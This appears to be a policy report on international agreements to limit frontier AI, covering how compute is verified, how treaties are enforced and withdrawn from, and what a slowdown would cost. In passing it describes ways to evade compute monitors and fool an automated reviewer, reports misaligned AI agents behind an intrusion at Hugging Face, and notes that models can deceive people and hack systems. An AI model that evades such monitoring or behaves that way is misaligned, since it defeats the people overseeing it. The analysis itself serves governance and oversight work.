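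The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that a faulty recording could stop the monitor from detecting undeclared work without any warning, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording and test the monitor regularly. An alarm would only show that the chip was doing something undeclared, which might have an innocent explanation. Two other research teams in 2026 trained software on examples of both permitted and forbidden work. Their software classified ordinary work with 97 to 98% accuracy but was less accurate on some kinds of disguised training.

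A simpler idea is to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that run a finished model for customers, so a data centre could keep fast connections within groups of, say, 128 chips and allow only slow ones between groups. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see any code. But researchers are finding ways to train with much less communication, so the limits might have to be tightened so far that they also interfered with permitted work.

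The chips themselves could eventually report what they are doing. Nvidia already sells chips with features that keep a customer's data private and can prove which code is running, but these features may not withstand an attack by a government. Scher and colleagues expect that features secure enough for an agreement would take two to five years to develop, plus time to build new chips or adapt old ones. Scher and Thiergart also describe a separate tamper-proof device that would sit beside an existing chip. They thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years.

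*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends using several methods at once and describes six layers: security features in chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 88%. In practice the methods are not fully independent, because a government that was very careful about secrecy would make several of them less effective at once.

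Baker and colleagues conclude that the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. It will probably still be possible to evade the technical layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. Their analysis covers only operations that use thousands of chips for several months, so it does not show that anyone could enforce much lower limits.

| Method | What it can show | State of development |
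|---|---|---|
| Registers and sales records | How many chips each owner should have | Usable now |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Usable now above about 10 MW |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Hidden sites and false declarations | Usable now; success hard to predict |
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Whether declared chips are still in place | Usable now, if governments allow access |
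| Slow connections between groups of chips | Whether the chips could train a large model together | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
| Power and network sensors | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Small-scale tests |
| Rerunning declared jobs | Whether the operator's accounts are true | Research; needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Security features in chips | Where a chip is and what it is running | Early versions exist; not secure against a government |

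If an agreement came into force soon, it would therefore have to rely mainly on people inside data centres. Where that was not enough, Scher and colleagues' treaty would require the operator to switch the chips off, and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This removes most of the technical difficulty, but the operator loses the use of the chips. A government might accept that for a few doubtful sites, but it would be very unlikely to accept it for the data centres that run its companies' most popular products.

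### Could anyone check a ban on research?

A halt agreement that also restricts research would be much harder to check, because people can test a new idea on very few chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study that found developers had worked out about half of the improvements in training methods behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The halt treaty would not require anyone to declare a cluster that small, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters.

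Many ideas that look good in small experiments stop working at a larger scale, and some of the most valuable improvements show their full benefit only in large models. A secret team would therefore need more chips to find out which of its ideas were useful, and using those chips would make it easier to detect.

Scher lists 28 methods that might help the powers check one another. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work would be the most effective for detecting secret projects. The halt treaty provides for interviews, and governments could also obtain international search warrants, since researchers tend to keep notes. He also lists lie detectors, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening employees, so the results could at most suggest whom to question further.

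Known AI companies would be easier to supervise. An automated reviewer could read all their code and show inspectors only the parts that seemed to break the rules. The companies would have to prove that they had submitted everything, and both governments would have to trust the reviewer, which might be an AI system that someone could fool. The halt treaty would also place auditors inside former AI labs, much as the US has kept full-time inspectors at its nuclear power stations since 1978.

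Scher also particularly values reviewing the code for training runs on monitored chips. If the code contained an unfamiliar method that could improve frontier models, inspectors could ask where it came from. A secret team could then still improve its methods but would struggle to use them at scale, because nearly all large clusters would be supervised. This protection depends on how well the search for hidden clusters works.

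Scher estimates that governments would need to watch thousands to tens of thousands of researchers who matter to frontier AI. He speculates that if the work became a crime, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. Even then, progress might not slow by the same proportion, since those who carried on might include some of the most capable and determined researchers.

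If AI systems could do research themselves, governments could monitor them more closely than people, with fewer legal and moral objections. But AI systems are easy to copy, and a project that used them would need few human researchers who might report it. A hidden data centre would then be enough to devise and test new methods. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge, and he is uncertain how easily countries could check compliance with a research ban.

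### How much would inspectors have to see?

The methods that work best today for checking compliance also expose the most confidential information. An inspector who can examine a data centre closely might learn how a lab trains its models, what its customers are doing, or how to break into its systems. The greatest loss would be a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copied them could run the model without paying to train it.

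Arms control treaties have dealt with similar fears by restricting what inspectors can do. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors watched the gates of some former missile factories. They could weigh large vehicles leaving and x-ray some of them, but could not enter the factories. Inspectors could likewise measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic from outside. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be enough without cameras, inspectors or special hardware inside. They would forbid inspectors to take away any data or storage devices.

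Military and intelligence sites are harder to check, because some have large clusters for work unrelated to AI and their owners may want no foreign monitoring at all. The draft treaty would allow more automated checks and less physical access at these sites, with stricter security rules for any inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that this could damage the agreement if other members thought it unfair. This approach would also rely on automated methods, which do not yet work well enough, in the places where a rival would be most suspicious. The fallback Scher and colleagues propose, switching off the chips, would be especially hard for an army or intelligence service to accept.

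Researchers are trying to design equipment that would prove compliance without revealing secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. For each piece of data that passes through, the gateway would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data.

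Later, the inspectors would choose some of the hashes and ask for the data behind them. The operator would send the data to a secure facility, which would recalculate the hashes to check that the data was genuine. The facility would then repeat the declared work and tell the inspectors only whether the results matched and the work was permitted.

Inspectors could check a random sample of records instead of examining everything. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *k* random checks find at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would find at least one about 96% of the time, however much data the site handled. This assumes that the facility can recognise a false record.

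Neither government would trust a chip that the other had built, and it is very hard to prove that a chip contains no hidden flaw. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore split the light in the optical cable so that the operator could see exactly what the inspectors received. Each side could then check the other's equipment without needing a processor that both trusted.

So far the gateway exists only as a specification, although its designers think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. It would have to be the only way for data to leave the building, so inspectors would still need to check the site for other connections. It would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out unnoticed, but would not stop the computation itself. The secure facility does not exist either, and it would be an attractive target for spies because it would handle data from many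 labs.

Governments could also misuse these methods against their own people. Software that monitors researchers for forbidden work could also monitor their political opinions, and a device that can switch off a foreign rival's chips could switch off a domestic critic's. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of such enforcement tools, and would limit monitoring to large-scale computing to avoid monitoring ordinary users. That limit is hard to combine with a low threshold. Scher and colleagues would monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s, which would cover many universities and small companies that don't work on frontier AI.

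## What happens if a party cheats or leaves?

Most proposals cover how to detect a breach in much more detail than what happens afterward. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and leave penalties and disputes to other researchers. The halt treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues goes furthest, with separate articles on disputes, the use of force and withdrawal.

### From complaint to force

Under Article XI of that treaty, a government that suspects another of cheating sends it a complaint and informs the Executive Council. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, but Scher and colleagues think AI advances too fast for that and even five days may be too long. If the explanation is unconvincing, the complaining government can take the matter to the Council and ask for a challenge inspection.

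If the Council finds a breach, it can order closer monitoring, require the offender to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. Article XII lists trade restrictions, limits on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The next step is "protective actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Governments should use these only as a last resort, though in an emergency they could skip the earlier steps. A government that took such action would have to publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

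Scher and colleagues mention force openly because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows the consequences. Their precedents include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas a strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

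Cutting off the supply of chips is a more usable penalty, at least against a mid-sized country. It would hurt China more than the United States, because China depends heavily on foreign chips, while the United States already has most of the world's AI computing capacity and could use it for years. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could eventually hurt American labs by withholding chips and chipmaking machinery, but all three depend on the United States for their security.

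### When the accused is the United States or China

Because the Council acts only by consensus, either the United States or China could block a finding that it had broken the treaty, and any penalty that required one. Both also have a veto in the UN Security Council, so an appeal there would not help.

Article XII lets any party with credible evidence of a serious breach bypass the veto and take protective action on its own, which the Council then reviews. But the review also needs consensus, so the United States could veto a finding that an American strike was unjustified. In a dispute between the United States and China, each would in practice judge its own case. Other members would have the same right to act, but few could use it against either country.

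The draft does not give the EU a role as adjudicator. Giving it a Council seat would not be enough, because the Council decides by consensus and the EU would only add a third veto. Negotiators would also have to bar the accused party from voting. The EU could then block or support a finding against either power. Beijing would probably object that most EU members are military allies of the United States. Washington might object that the European Commission already regulates American labs and can fine them.

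The EU might have a better chance of being accepted as a fact-finder. Challenge inspectors must be acceptable to both the accused and the accuser under the current draft, and European specialists might satisfy both. A public report that thousands of chips were missing from a declared site would have some influence even if the inspectors could not punish anyone. But the inspectors would need access, which the draft allows the accused power to refuse.

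### How quickly could a party break out?

Any response has to work within the breakout time, before the country has finished training a forbidden model. Suppose a country has one million H100-equivalents and wants to train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest of the proposed strict thresholds. The training time is:

total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

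Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At full speed, a million of them would finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 10²⁷ ÷ (10⁶ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) seconds, or about 12 days. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, they would need 29 days. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) uses the same formula but assumes 55% of full speed and 8-bit numbers, which would shorten the run to between 10 and 11 days.

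The 29-day figure assumes that the chips are intact, powered and connected by a fast network, that the code and data are ready, and that the first attempt succeeds, so a real project would probably take longer. Still, a million H100-equivalents is less than 6% of Stanford HAI's world total, and about half of what Epoch AI's middle estimate implies for China.

Trade sanctions would probably take too long to stop such a run. Even if everyone met the treaty's deadlines and nobody used a veto, giving an explanation and opening a site to inspectors could take six of the 29 days. The condition of the chips when the breakout began would therefore matter more than the severity of the sanctions.

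| Condition of the chips | What the country would have to do first | Approximate breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| Running permitted models | Switch to training and replace any slow connections | A month or a little more |
| Switched off but intact | Restart and test the data centres | A month plus the restart |
| Dismantled, with chip factories still working | Obtain a million chips and build somewhere to house them | Probably a year or more |
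| Dismantled along with the chip supply chain | Rebuild the industry | A decade or more |

The estimate in the third row depends partly on how long it takes to build a data centre. A million H100s and their supporting equipment draw about a gigawatt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites 12 months as the fastest planned construction time for a data centre of that size, though a developer has completed one frontier facility in about four months. Scher and colleagues estimated the decade in the last row. Switching chips off adds little to the breakout time, but it makes cheating easier to notice.

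Scher and colleagues also mention ways to stop a breakout remotely, but leave these out of the treaty text. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips. New chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep working. Countries could also place important data centres in a third country, which could seize them if their owner left the agreement. All of these would work faster than sanctions, but they would create new dangers. A government might disable its rival's chips during a crisis over Taiwan, or a hacker might gain control of the switch.

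### When should the limits end?

Finke considers an agreement in which China and the NATO countries limit the computation used to train AI models. Its members would also have to agree on why they wanted the limit, because the purpose determines when the limit is no longer needed. Before lifting the limit, a government worried about losing control of AI would want evidence that people could control more powerful models. One worried about engineered diseases would want better safeguards against misuse, and one worried about unemployment might want a plan for displaced workers. All three could agree to the same limit and later disagree about whether to lift it.

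Governments' beliefs about AI would matter too. Finke expects governments that see a grave danger to accept more intrusion and less familiar rules, much as states accepted international nuclear inspections. Governments that expect large benefits from AI would care more about lifting the limit as soon as it was safe, because every unnecessary year would delay those benefits. Finke assumes that the members hold both beliefs, so he gives the most weight to how closely a rule tracks the real danger, followed by each country's freedom to leave, ease of checking and precedent, in that order.

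| Exit rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Everyone knows when the limit ends | It may end while the danger remains, and labs can prepare to race |
| Renewal by agreement | Governments can use what they have learned | A single refusal may end the limit |
| Release when safety conditions are met | The limit can last as long as the danger | The conditions are hard to define and easy to manipulate |
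| Withdrawal on notice | Governments are more willing to join | A country can leave before the danger has passed |

Safety conditions for lifting a limit come closest to the purpose of an agreement, but nobody knows how to write good ones. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model. None found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted its limit too early. Labs would also have a strong incentive to pass the test without making their models safer. If the condition were a period without AI accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an accident deliberately.

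Finke would therefore postpone choosing the conditions for relaxing the limit. The limit would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. Finke bases this approach on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed countries to research before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits two years later. Finke would apply the AI limit from the start because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer.

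Scher and colleagues' treaty has no end date, so the halt would stay in place if the parties deadlocked over safety conditions. Under Finke's plan, a deadlock would let the limit lapse after five years, or seven with the extension. Governments might be more willing to sign Finke's plan, but people who think superintelligence would be catastrophic would have good reason to prefer Scher and colleagues' treaty.

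The two proposals also differ on withdrawal. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre, so that members could resume development before an outsider caught up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Scher and colleagues require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After leaving, it could still face protective actions. A great power might refuse to sign on those terms, or sign and then keep its chips when it left.

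### What withdrawal clauses have done

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty let a country withdraw if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. Scher and colleagues copy this wording, which requires a government to give a reason for withdrawing but lets that government decide whether the reason is good enough.

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 but reversed the decision before the notice period ended. It withdrew again in 2003, blaming hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many members of the treaty do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still considers North Korea in violation. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept its programme despite the UN sanctions that followed. Sanctions are therefore unlikely to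 stop China or the United States, which are richer and less isolated, from breaking or leaving an AI agreement.

None of the nuclear treaty's roughly 190 other members has used the withdrawal clause. This is encouraging, but many of them never wanted nuclear weapons, and three countries that did (India, Pakistan and Israel) never joined.

The ABM Treaty is a better test of whether an agreement can bind great powers, because the United States and the Soviet Union each gave up a possible military advantage by limiting their missile defences. The treaty had no end date and lasted thirty years, but Russia could not stop the United States from withdrawing in 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and rogue states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet Union collapsed.

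A country can also stop complying without formally leaving. Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty in 2023, accusing the United States of breaking it. An AI agreement would need a response to suspension as well as withdrawal, because inspectors could lose access to data centres on the day a government announced a suspension.

### Can an agreement last without a stronger power to enforce it?

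Sceptics argue that no sanction can force a great power to comply. Finke largely accepts this and expects a country that breaks an AI agreement to suffer mainly damage to its reputation, unless governments can remotely disable each other's chips.

Supporters argue that an agreement can last as long as each side prefers it to renewed racing. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two countries do not need to trust each other as long as cheating is easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that complying is in their interest. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years, which supports this view, but its end shows how much such an agreement depends on each side's interests staying the same.

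In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that pause AI development, where the penalty for a secret advance is that the other country resumes racing. Gan gives cooperation a value of 2.5 to each country, open racing 1.0 and a successful secret advance 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile if the rival has about a 32% chance of discovering it in time, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. Inspectors would not have to catch every cheat, but few governments would be comfortable with that level of monitoring, because about two-thirds of secret advances would still succeed.

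The rival also has to discover the advance early enough to respond. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had paused. This is longer than the 29 days in the earlier example because it includes research, not just one training run. As both countries acquire more computing capacity during the pause, the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors therefore have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more. In Gan's main example, monitoring starts to cost more than cooperation is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting.

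Gan chose the values for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that even a temporary lead is valuable. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader resumes on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first. Cheating would be less tempting if only the final result mattered. The general point about growing computing capacity is more reliable, and it supports the limits on chip production in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues.

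The threat to resume racing also has to be credible. In Gan's much more dangerous scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, the leader does better to stay paused even after catching the follower cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. Governments that feared superintelligence most would therefore find it hardest to deter cheating by threatening to build it themselves. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the threat of force, which has a similar weakness between nuclear powers because carrying it out could be worse than tolerating the breach.

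## What would a slowdown cost, and who would gain?

Inspections and penalties only matter if governments want a slowdown, and that depends on what each expects to lose by it. In "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement, staff at the labs wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than anyone could understand or control. The staff wanted the option to slow down to allow more time for security measures and oversight. But they wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together.

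The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that people could sign the letter without believing that a slowdown was needed yet. The signatures therefore show that many insiders are worried, but not how many would accept the downsides of a slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), neither was likely to act on it alone, because any lab would fall behind if it slowed down while the others continued.

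### Amodei's plan

Six weeks later Anthropic's chief executive went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the labs must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the intrusion at Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

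His plan has three steps:

1. Each lab gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, because competition law may forbid rivals to make such a deal.
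3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of ambition for this step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

Amodei thinks that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. But he also wants the democracies to stay ahead of China, and says any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" that American companies have. Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks this passage in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. To protect the American lead, Amodei would stop selling China AI chips and the machines that make them, act against unauthorised distillation of American models, and tighten security at the labs.

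Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within a day and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk also supported the idea, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). But Musk doubted that research itself would slow, though he thought companies could keep new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Keeping capabilities from the public would do little about the danger that worries Amodei most, which comes from models that labs use internally to build better ones.

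In November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a lab could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### How far behind is China?

Amodei would limit the slowdown to the American lead over China, so that lead is the most time his plan could gain unless China joins. Most estimates put the lead at around seven months. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

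CAISI, the American government's testing body, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models and concluded that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows the gap holding fairly steady. CAISI tested the model privately and may have caught weaknesses that public tests miss, but it is also part of a government that wants the United States to be ahead.

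Some published figures are smaller, but most of them measure something else. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download) match, on cyber tasks, closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, but that is a gap between open and closed models, not between countries. The 2.7% gap in Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which Caixin Global (2026) reports, is a difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models, and doesn't show how many months China would need to close it.

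The newest figure, from December 2026, is 93 days. That is how long Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, took to reach a level previously associated with a closed American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). But the model was still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index, so the figure does not measure its lag behind the frontier.

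General scores can also hide large differences in the abilities most relevant to an agreement. The British and American institutes jointly tested an earlier model, Kimi K3, on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that leading American models scored 76.2% and gained full control of the target in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and never gained full control. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the test compared the models' abilities rather than what the public could get them to do.

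The method matters too, because labs release models at intervals. Suppose a Chinese model released in September scores between an American model from January and a better one from May. The gap is eight months measured from the January model and four months measured from the May one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' results and compare those. Release dates also understate the American lead, because American labs often use their best models internally for months before selling them. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead for this reason, which would bring it to about nine months.

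### Spending the lead

Suppose American labs are seven months ahead and work at half speed while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and runs out after 14 months. By then the slowdown has delayed American progress by seven months. Stopping completely would cause the same delay but use up the lead in seven months. So if Chinese progress doesn't change, the United States cannot delay its own progress by more than its lead without falling behind. Amodei's year or two is longer than a lead of either seven or nine months.

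But Chinese progress would probably slow too, because some of it depends on American progress. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America's advantage in computing capacity alone should give it a lead of about 13 months. Chinese labs make up about half of that by distilling American models. If American labs held their models for an extra six months before release, Chinese labs would have about six months' less new material to copy, and the gap might hardly change.

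The same estimate suggests that American labs could give up a lot of computing capacity without losing the lead. It assumes that they have about 16 times as much as their Chinese rivals, which is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for a little over three months of the lead. Halving American capacity would therefore shorten the lead by about three months, and a three-quarters cut would shorten it by six and a half.

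ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on computing or on automated research would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it, and that Washington could regulate its labs without an agreement with China. That would remove one of the main arguments for a three-power agreement. But there is little evidence on distillation, and the estimate of how many months of lead an advantage in chips provides comes from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over that work, a month's lead could matter much more than it does now. Distillation may also be ending for other reasons. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects them to find ways around the defences.

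The delays Amodei has proposed so far are well short of a year. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated their effects with a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
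| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and they assume that a lab applies the waiting period to every improvement in its models. Even the longest delay would use up only part of a seven-month lead. Lifland also estimated that postponing one large training run by six weeks while research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. A pause that lets researchers keep working on everything else therefore gains much less time than its length suggests.

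Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is necessary. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any estimate of the American lead, so the United States would need China's agreement. He would have American labs pause their AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that Washington was serious. If negotiations failed and China kept racing, the labs would resume their research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

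### Freezing the lead

If the United States and China both slowed down, neither would fall behind by slowing alone, but China's current lag might become permanent. If both worked at half speed, China would take 14 months, rather than seven, to cover the present gap. If both stopped, China would stay behind for as long as the halt lasted. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Chinese state media have already accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance.

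A common ceiling has the opposite effect, because American labs would reach it first and have to wait while Chinese labs, and perhaps European ones, caught up. The United States therefore has reason to prefer equal cuts in speed, while China has reason to prefer a ceiling slightly above what American labs can do now. Most of the proposed treaties with a strict threshold use ceilings. The halt treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would set the ceiling below what labs in both countries have already reached, so American labs would keep their better existing models but could not extend their lead by building larger ones.

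Amodei's plan is harder to carry out than either. He wants the United States to slow down while hindering China's progress, and then to get China's cooperation. Shultz objects that this antagonises the country whose help is most necessary, and that Amodei assumes without evidence that people in China do not worry about losing control of AI. Amodei would reply that Chinese projects are not slowing down, so a larger lead makes an American slowdown possible. Both could be right, in which case the export controls might allow a slowdown of a few months now but prevent a longer joint one later.

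### When is restraint rational?

Suppose two governments each decide whether to restrain their labs without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how much one government values each outcome.

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 or 4 | 1 |

Let *p* be the chance that the other side restrains its labs, and *T* the value of racing when it does. Restraint is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth *Tp* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better when *p*(4 − *T*) is greater than 1.

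If racing alone is worth 2, restraint is better whenever the other side is more than 50% likely to comply. Each government would like to restrain its labs but is afraid of being the only one to do so, and reassurance can solve that. If racing alone is worth 4, the left side of the formula is zero, so racing is better even if the other side is certain to comply. Promises cannot help then, because each government would want to break its own.

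How much a government values racing alone depends on its beliefs about AI. The value is 2 if the government thinks that even the winner might lose control of its AI, or that winning would bring no lasting advantage. It is 4 if the government thinks it could control the AI and use it to dominate its rivals. As a rough illustration, suppose winning with AI under control is worth 5 and losing control is worth −5. Racing alone is then worth 4 if the chance of losing control is 10%, and 2 if the chance is 30%. If both governments put the chance above 20%, an agreement between them becomes possible without any penalties. This calculation is simplified because it keeps the other values in the table fixed, whereas a government that feared disaster would also place a lower value on a race it lost.

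Monitoring can make an agreement work even if racing alone is worth 4. Suppose each side has an even chance of discovering the other's cheating early enough to start racing too, in which case both get 1. Cheating is then worth 2.5 on average, and being cheated is worth 0.5. Restraint is again the better choice if the other side is more than 50% likely to comply. If the chance of discovery is one in three or lower, restraint is never the better choice.

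The table also treats the two governments as equals, although they are not. If the United States can slow down for a few months and remain ahead, holding back while China races might be worth 1.5 to it. Restraint is then its better choice whatever China does, as long as racing while China holds back is worth only 2. ChinaTalk describes this case, which lasts only as long as the American lead.

A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, models the race in more detail. The model includes the gap between the two sides, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. In one possible outcome, the leader pauses while the follower hurries to overtake it. The follower stops hurrying if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its chip supply is cut. If this is right, giving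 Beijing good evidence about incidents like the one at Hugging Face could do more for an agreement than tighter export controls. However, nobody has tested the model's result against what Chinese officials believe.

### What would the extra time buy?

Amodei thought a pause made little sense when campaigners asked for one in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models were too weak to deceive people or break into computers in any serious way, so researchers could not study how to prevent either. Today's models do both, and he thinks researchers can learn far more from them. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* lists his uses for the time a slowdown would provide: running the labs more carefully, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and testing.

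This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much a year of such work would reduce the danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that careful management and moderate caution would be enough for systems much more powerful than today's. No country has slowed its frontier labs for a year, so there is no earlier case to learn from.

The benefit for testing is clearer, since evaluators with two more months with a model can run longer tests and ask the lab to fix what they find. However, Amodei's waiting period restricts only the use of a new model to improve later ones. It would not by itself have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities.

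Extra time would also let lawmakers catch up, though a year's delay in the United States might bring more argument instead of a federal law. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that voluntary steps can substitute for legislation. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf notes that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR, by contrast, cannot fine Anthropic. By November, Amodei wanted the law to require evaluators and to let the government block dangerous models, which partly answers Karpf's criticism.

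### What would people lose?

A slowdown may do the most harm in medicine. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If Amodei is right, a slowdown would cause deaths by delaying cures. ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *ModelTalk* raises the question of how far an 18-month pause would set back cancer cures, but there is no reliable estimate.

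Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on the benefits lost and on how much the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe. Suppose AI would bring equal benefits every year for fifty years, and a catastrophe at the start would destroy all of them. A one-year delay would lose 2% of the total, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than two percentage points, for example from 10% to below 8%. The required reduction would be smaller if the calculation also counted the people whom the catastrophe would kill, but larger for someone who is already ill and needs an AI-developed treatment this year.

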